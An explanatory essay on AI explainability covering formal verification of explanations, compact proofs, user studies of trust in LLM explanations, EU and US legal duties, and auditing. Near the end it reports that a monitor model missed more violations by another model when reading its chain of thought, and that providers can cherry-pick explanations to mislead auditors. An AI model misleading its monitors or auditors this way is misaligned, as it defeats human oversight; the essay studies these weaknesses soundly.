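The best way to find out which restrictions work is to try them on networks whose procedure is already known. Researchers could build small networks that sum three numbers, some starting with the first two and others with the last two, and give them to colleagues without revealing which is which. A good method should identify the right procedure, reject the wrong one, and find neither in a network with random weights. A method that failed these tests would be hard to trust on any other network, though passing them wouldn't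 guarantee that it works on large ones.

Nobody knows the true procedure of a commercial language model in advance, so researchers can only rule out competing accounts of it. A successful swap rules out only the accounts that predicted a different result. For instance, suppressing the preeclampsia features did not show whether the model had compared preeclampsia with other diagnoses or had gone directly from preeclampsia to "visual disturbances".

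To decide between those two accounts, a researcher has to find an intervention for which they predict different outputs. If two accounts predict the same output for every possible intervention, they imply the same claims about what would have changed the answer.

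## The view that only a proof certifies

Swapping activations inside a network or deleting words from a prompt tests only the cases that someone runs. Advocates of formal methods hold that such tests can never provide a guarantee, because any untested case may be an exception. They want a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set, and many think explanations should come with such proofs too.

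Part of their case is that people read ordinary explanations as guarantees. If an explanation highlights four of a patient's readings, a doctor may assume that those four settled the answer. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compared their own proofs with heuristic methods that also select a set of features as decisive. In most cases, holding the heuristics' chosen features fixed did not guarantee that the prediction would stay the same.

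### Sufficient reasons

Let $f$ be a model that gives each input one of a fixed set of answers, and let $x$ be the input whose answer we want to explain. A set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason for $f(x)$ if

$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x).$$

On the left, the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and all the others ($\bar S$) take their values from $z$. The condition means that no combination of values for the other features can change the answer. The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for minimal sets, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed.

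Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income and no past default, and also anyone who has a guarantor. One applicant meets all three conditions. Her guarantor is a sufficient reason for the approval, because the rule approves her whatever her income and past defaults. Her high income and lack of past defaults are together also a sufficient reason, because the rule approves her with or without a guarantor. Both reasons are minimal, meaning that neither would be sufficient if any part were removed, so even a proved explanation need not be the only one.

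Now suppose the lender's program checks income and defaults first, and approves this applicant without reading the guarantor field. The guarantor is still a minimal sufficient reason, because the definition depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs. Two programs that compute the same function have the same sufficient reasons, even if they work differently. A sufficient reason therefore guarantees the decision but doesn't support any claim about the process that produced it.

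Readers can also easily draw a false absence claim from a sufficient reason. The reason "she has a guarantor" leaves out income, but the program may have based its decision on income. A stronger condition does support absence claims. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input. If all the fields in a medical record except age form such a set, then changing the age never changes the answer, whatever the other fields contain. Running the model at a hundred different ages could not establish that. Even with such a proof, the model could still use a field closely related to age, such as whether the patient has retired.

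### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal sufficient reason starts with the whole input and tries to free each feature in turn. At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether any allowed values of the freed features change the answer. If none do, the feature stays free; otherwise it goes back into the explanation. The explanation the loan applicant receives therefore depends on the order in which features are freed. Freeing income first leads to "guarantor", and freeing the guarantor first leads to "high income and no default".

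A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by calculating with ranges. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* describes a small network with three inputs between 0 and 1, which assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient for that result, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron that computes $2x_1+2x_2+x_3$ then lies between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges through to the output gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the first input is.

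Ranges can also be too wide. If two neurons both equal the same input, their difference is always 0, but range arithmetic only places it between −1 and 1. When the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In networks that use ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and treating these cases separately gives tighter bounds. But every split can double the number of cases, so researchers set a time limit.

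They also usually limit how far the freed features may move, because without a limit, explanations of complex models tend to be too large to be useful. For images, a typical guarantee covers only changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) sped up this procedure with an algorithm called FaVeX. It first tries to free many features together. It also reuses the case splits from earlier queries and starts each search for a changed answer from the input that came closest to changing the answer in the previous search. The table shows its results for networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The two larger neuron counts are for versions that read colour images.

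| ReLU neurons | Images explained | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 3 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

On the smallest network, freeing one pixel at a time without these improvements took 183 seconds. On the largest, the main obstacle was the time limit, because the standard definition puts a pixel into the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. Under that definition, each image took about four hours and the explanation contained 452 pixels, but the verifier had not found a changed answer for any of them.

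The researchers therefore changed the definition. Pixels on which the verifier times out now form a separate "unknown" group, and they are also allowed to vary while the verifier tests the remaining pixels. This makes changed answers easier to find. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, 207 produced a changed answer and about 250 remained unknown. The 207 are more informative, but they change the answer only in combination with other pixels, including unknown ones. The guarantee is real, but an explanation that covers more than half of an image is hard to use. The two larger networks were also trained to be robust to small changes, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder to verify.

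### Why small explanations are hard to find

A single verification query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a minimal reason requires about one query per feature. Finding the *smallest* reason is harder because it requires determining whether *there is* a set of at most $k$ features such that, *for all* values of the others, the answer stays the same. Problems with this structure form the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Bassan, Huang and Katz credit Barceló and colleagues with proving in 2020 that, for neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is at least as hard as any problem in that class. Under standard assumptions, even with instant answers to verification queries, finding it would take exponentially many of them in the worst case.

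Part of the difficulty comes from the way features interact. A neural additive model runs each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this structure makes the smallest sufficient reason easy to find. Suppose the total score is 5, any score of at least 0 means "yes", and changing the four features can lower the score by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 respectively. Features can be left out of the reason, starting with the smallest drop, as long as their drops total no more than 5. This leaves out the first two features, and the other two form a smallest sufficient reason. After a preparatory step for each feature, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

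This advantage disappears if the model also adds terms that depend on several features at once. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if the number of features per term never exceeds a fixed constant. The paper also gives efficient methods that work when few of these terms overlap, or under a stricter definition that rejects some valid explanations. In a transformer, attention lets each token interact with all the tokens before it, so the overlap is about as large as possible.

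These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier to explain, as the small digit classifiers were. Merging similar neurons can also help. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges them to build a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original's outputs, so any sufficient reason for the smaller network is also one for the original.

### Guarantees that hold with some probability

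Another way to get smaller explanations is to allow exceptions. A set $S$ is a $\delta$-sufficient reason if

$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\big)\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over inputs. With $\delta=1$ this is essentially the original definition, restricted to inputs that can occur under $\mathcal D$.

Suppose 10 per cent of the lender's applicants have a past default, half have a guarantor, and these facts are independent of each other and of income. The lender then approves 95 per cent of applicants with a high income, so "high income" alone is a 0.95-sufficient reason. The other 5 per cent are exactly those with a default and no guarantor, whom the lender always rejects, so the 95 per cent guarantee gives them no protection. The figure also depends on the distribution of applicants, and would fall if defaults became more common.

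Probabilistic reasons can also be uninformative. Suppose an insurer pays a claim if two inspectors' reports agree, and each report independently records damage in 10 per cent of cases. For a claim on which both reports record damage, fixing both makes payment certain. Fixing only one lowers the probability of payment to 0.1, the chance that the other also records damage. Fixing neither raises it to $0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$, so with $\delta=0.8$ the empty set is a sufficient reason. A search that frees one feature at a time would never find it, because freeing either report first lowers the probability below $\delta$.

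Bassan, Huang and Katz trace much of the difficulty of computing probabilistic reasons for a single decision to the fact that fixing more features can break the guarantee. Ordinary sufficient reasons don't have this problem, so freeing features one at a time reliably gives a minimal set. With probabilistic reasons, finding even a minimal set is NP-hard for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

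They also show that averaging over all inputs removes most of the difficulty. In the insurance example, the average probability of keeping the same answer is 0.70 with neither report fixed, 0.82 with one and 1 with both. They prove that, for any model, fixing more features never lowers this average. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, one can therefore find a minimal global reason in polynomial time, even for a neural network, and come within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, they prove that no efficient method can guarantee a reason within any constant factor of the smallest. A patient asking about one answer therefore faces the harder problem, and a guarantee based on a dataset covers only the records in it.

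### Shorter proofs from better accounts

Sufficient reasons describe what a model outputs for given inputs, but not how it computes those outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. On a finite task, running the model on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism, but a correct account of the mechanism should allow a shorter proof. They therefore judge an account by how short a proof it allows and how close the proved bound is to the true accuracy.

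The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million, few enough to test every one. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates, almost regardless of its position.

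Knowing this structure reduces the number of inputs to check. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worst one alone. To prove that the model is right about (7, 12, 50, 20), it is enough to check the sequences that end in 20 and contain 50 and at most one other number from the original four. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst about any part of the network that the account doesn't explain.

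| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that a better account of the network can prove a higher accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The third proof uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with certain inputs, which doubles the accuracy it can prove. The proofs were also tighter for models whose attention scores came closer to depending on size alone, although the relationship was loose.

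A tight bound is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism. It shows that the parts the account describes are enough to guarantee that accuracy, even if the rest of the network behaves as badly as possible. It doesn't rule out another account that would lead to an equally good proof. Because the bound concerns accuracy over all inputs, it can't explain why the model was wrong about a particular sequence.

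*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations produced by other methods. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes later work on networks that learn group operations, a family of algebraic tasks, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Researchers previously had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task, but the same paper outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, this method gave meaningful bounds for single feed-forward layers, but the bounds for the whole model were too loose to guarantee anything.

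They become loose because small errors add up. If $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ bounds the error of the account before layer $\ell$, and that layer can stretch differences by at most a factor $K_\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell\ \le\ K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+e_\ell,$$

where $e_\ell$ is the new error in that layer. If every layer can double an error, an initial 0.001 may exceed 1 after ten layers. The true errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if someone knows why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of a transformer's blocks, combines their errors by a similar rule.

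### The distance to large generative models

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained has about 17 million parameters, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, has roughly 3 billion. Their method also works only on feed-forward ReLU networks, and they expect that applying it to text may require substantial changes.

Researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits in image classifiers that provably agree with the full network over a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, hold for all small changes to an input.

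In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far the readable networks that researchers substitute for parts of GPT-2 can depart from the parts they replace. For a sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the largest error in any coordinate was typically below 1. That isn't very reassuring, since rewording a sentence changed GPT-2's own activations by similar amounts. The bounds were looser in later layers. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with verification in mind tightened its bound by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were then guaranteed to stay among the strongest when someone replaced words with synonyms.

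These proofs also start from activations inside the model rather than from the prompt. Verifiers can't yet propagate a set of prompts through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff collected activations at each layer and proved their bounds for the region those activations span. The bounds don't cover a reworded prompt whose activations fall outside that region.

Larger computers alone won't close the gap, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with prompt length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A verifier can check many of them together by enclosing the vectors for a word and its synonyms in one region. A proof for that region holds for all the synonyms, but the region also contains vectors that belong to no word, so the proof may fail because of an input that nobody could type.

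The outputs cause similar trouble. One can state precisely that "no" must have a higher score than "yes" as the next token. But if the model first writes a chain of thought, the proof has to cover every chain it might write. And if the answer is a paragraph, the rule for sorting texts into decisions has to be written as a formula.

Gross and colleagues' method applies to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, such as accuracy at finding the largest number. Many of the properties that people care about most, including honesty, have no such specification. To prove that a model is honest, one would have to define mathematically what the model believes and when a text misrepresents those beliefs. A developer could instead prove that a second network, trained to detect lies, never flags the model's answers, but that proof would be valid even if the detector missed half the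 lies.

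## What an explanation can establish for users, auditors and courts

Running a verifier requires the model's weights, and even repeating a run requires access to the model and the original prompt. Most people who receive an explanation have none of these. A patient, a loan applicant or a judge usually has only the decision, a written explanation and some knowledge of the case.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

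Users often read an explanation to decide whether to accept the model's answer. It helps them only if it makes them accept right answers more often, or wrong ones less often. Suppose a model is right in a share $r$ of cases, and an explanation raises the acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by $d$. The share of cases that users judge correctly then changes by

$$rd-(1-r)d=(2r-1)d.$$

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation that makes people accept both right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often improves the accuracy of their judgements by 8 points, even though it doesn't help them tell which answers to trust. If the model is right half the time, the gain is zero. Researchers who test explanations on mostly right answers can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement.

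*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations increased readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty reduced the overestimate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates who knew some maths, physics and chemistry. They showed each participant eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

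| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, since half the answers were wrong.)

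Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full reasoning text judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain a difference of six points. The clearest effect is that people accepted more right answers after reading the full reasoning or an argument for the answer.

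DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments, but a different model had solved the problems, so the arguments could not show how that model reached its answers. Even so, people who read them accepted more answers. Participants also rated the reasoning text and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although, of these explanations, only the reasoning text could have affected that answer.

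Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model's predictions were right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the prediction answered 48.5 per cent of questions correctly, and people who also saw an explanation from a language model answered 72.5 per cent correctly. When the prediction was wrong, the people who saw explanations still answered correctly less than half the time, so they must have agreed with more than 87 per cent of the right predictions.

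One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage. Few participants in the science study could check a derivation this way. If so, an explanation's usefulness for this purpose depends mainly on whether readers can check it against the problem, and very little on whether it is faithful to the model.

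Evidence from outside the model can serve the same purpose. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with two documents that each verdict relied on. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the system was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The documents were one click away in the same window, whereas in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

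These studies concern whether the answer is right. A rejected applicant may instead want to know whether the explanation is faithful, and reading it is a poor way to find out. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones.

### What practitioners check

Specialists do not always test the explanation methods they choose, though users might reasonably assume that they do. For an ICML 2026 paper on the foundations of explainability research, also called *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eight of them (23.5 per cent) had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because the explanation fitted their expectations.

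The true share without good evidence of faithfulness may be higher, because the most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge (44.1 per cent), tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sanity checks were used by 38.2 per cent and quantitative metrics by 35.3 per cent, with some people using several methods. Respondents most often chose their explanation method because it was easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent), and 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Three quarters nevertheless said explanations had helped them at least moderately. They may be right, because a developer who uses a heat map to find a bug can confirm the bug independently.

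With only 34 respondents, these percentages are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its labels, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11 per cent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. If the labels are right, most papers that claimed to evaluate faithfulness did not formally define what an explanation should achieve.

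### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a person subject to a fully automated decision the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer's finances as inadequate.

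The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets must show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

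The words "actually applied" require a faithful account, though not a very detailed one, so that people can contest the decision. But the court suggests an influence claim, such as "With €5,000 more income, you would have been accepted", which doesn't reveal the procedure. The company can test that claim by running the model on the altered data. If it asks a language model for a reason and forwards the reply untested, it has little basis for saying that the principles in the reply were actually applied.

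Article 86 of the AI Act instead entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit and recruitment, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. A bank might explain that a loan officer saw the applicant's score and that the bank rejects everyone below 600. It could truthfully say this without knowing how the model computed the score. Article 86 would probably not help the heart patient, since diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is high-risk under a different annex.

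The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. Amendments in force since July have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right may already apply, but people may find it hard to enforce before the rules that define and document high-risk systems take effect. Verma, Padh and Thelisson write in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that the Act contains no specific rules or techniques for making systems explainable.

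In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the rejection. Under the regulation's official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Under the commentary, lenders that use a points system may select the reasons in more than one way. They may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for time in her job and 12 for her existing debts. People who only just passed average 22 for time in job and 27 for debts, so her largest shortfall is on debts. All applicants average 30 for time in job and 25 for debts,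 so against them her largest shortfall is on time in her job. As with attributions, the main reason depends on the baseline, and both answers are accurate.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that the lenders can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and lenders and applicants would be unwise to rely on its circulars now. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

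An applicant can use a list of reasons to spot an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. But none of these rules requires the explanation to establish that a factor played no part in the decision. Someone who suspects that a lender rejected her because of her sex needs evidence of whether her sex affected the decision, and a true statement about her income doesn't provide it.

### Reasons as commitments

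Some people think it matters less whether a stated reason is faithful to the process behind a decision, because the main point of giving reasons is to be answerable for them. A judge has to defend her written reasons on appeal, whatever she was really thinking. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have similarly reviewed a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it.

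Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) apply part of this idea to AI in *Follow the Norm*. They argue that people have always held each other accountable by judging the accounts they offer, because nobody can observe the process inside a person's head. They therefore treat a model's rationale as evidence for an audit, even if the model wrote it after the decision. They don't claim that the model is morally responsible or that its rationale legally binds the company behind it.

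Researchers trained three small models on everyday norms about fairness and cheating, and trained other versions on inverted norms. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether a personal assistant should reveal a user's financial secret to the user's partner. The models trained on inverted norms justified their choices more by self-interest and less by safety. Instructions in the system prompt could suppress or bring out the same kind of justification. The rationales therefore contained information about how people had trained and configured the models. Because companies control the training and the instructions, this is also a good reason to hold them to their systems' rationales.

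Suppose a clinic adopts the heart model's stated reason and says that normal readings lead to a "no". The man in his sixties who had the same readings but got a "yes" then has a strong complaint, and he doesn't need to prove anything about the model's activations. The clinic must either change the answer or give a better reason. If reasons are treated as commitments, an organisation that gives an unfaithful explanation has broken one, so it has an incentive to test explanations before issuing them.

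But a commitment is useful only if someone can find out when it has been broken. The older man would have to know about the younger one. An organisation can also keep to a stated rule that was never the real reason. If a lender rejects women with short employment records and gives the record as the reason, someone can detect the inconsistency only by comparing these women with men whose records are equally short. An applicant rarely has the men's records, but an auditor might.

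### What auditors can check

Verma and colleagues distinguish explainability from auditability, which lets an independent party assess a system against a standard. An auditor can find that a system treats similar applicants differently without being able to explain why. How much auditors can establish depends mostly on how much access they have.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims this can test |
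|---|---|---|
| Past inputs and outputs | Compare similar cases and groups of people | Can refute stated rules and guarantees, but gives only indirect evidence of influence |
| Queries to the system | Change one detail at a time and repeat runs | Influence and prediction, and absence within the range tested |
| Weights, training records and logs | Intervene on activations and replay past decisions | Process claims in part, and guarantees for small networks |

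Someone who sees only a system's outputs can refute a stated rule with one well-chosen pair of cases, but finding out what made the two outputs differ is much harder. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica compared the program's scores with what happened later and found racial bias. Race was not one of the program's inputs, so the comparison could not show which inputs were responsible.

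Stated reasons are weaker evidence than the decisions themselves. A provider can choose or shape explanations to mislead, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors have great difficulty detecting this even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations. The paper recommends standardised, reproducible procedures instead of attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. Written reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports a British government test in which a model missed more violations by another model when it could read that model's full chain of thought as well as its actions.

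Queries allow an auditor to test influence directly, and they also make limited absence claims possible. Suppose an auditor draws 300 patient records at random, changes only the age in each and finds that the answer never changes. If age affected the answer in 1 per cent of such records, the probability of this result would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05.$$

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that age changes the answer in fewer than 1 per cent of records like these, provided the sampler's random draws are held fixed or the runs are repeated. The auditor cannot conclude that age played no part for a particular patient, who could be one of the exceptions or have a record unlike any in the sample. To settle that patient's case, the auditor has to query the model with the patient's record.

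The queries must also reach the system that made the decision. A language model's answer depends on its version, its system prompt and any documents the software added to the request. If the provider changed any of these after a decision in March, queries run in October may provide little evidence about that decision.

Full access can solve this problem if the provider kept the old model, the complete prompt and the random draws. The auditor can then replay the March decision, change one detail and see whether the result changes. With the weights, the auditor can also intervene on activations, which can refute a stated procedure but may leave several others possible. Weights without logs are much less useful for a dispute about one person, because nobody can replay a prompt that the provider didn't keep. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation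 and logs. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may find those records more useful than the explanation she received.
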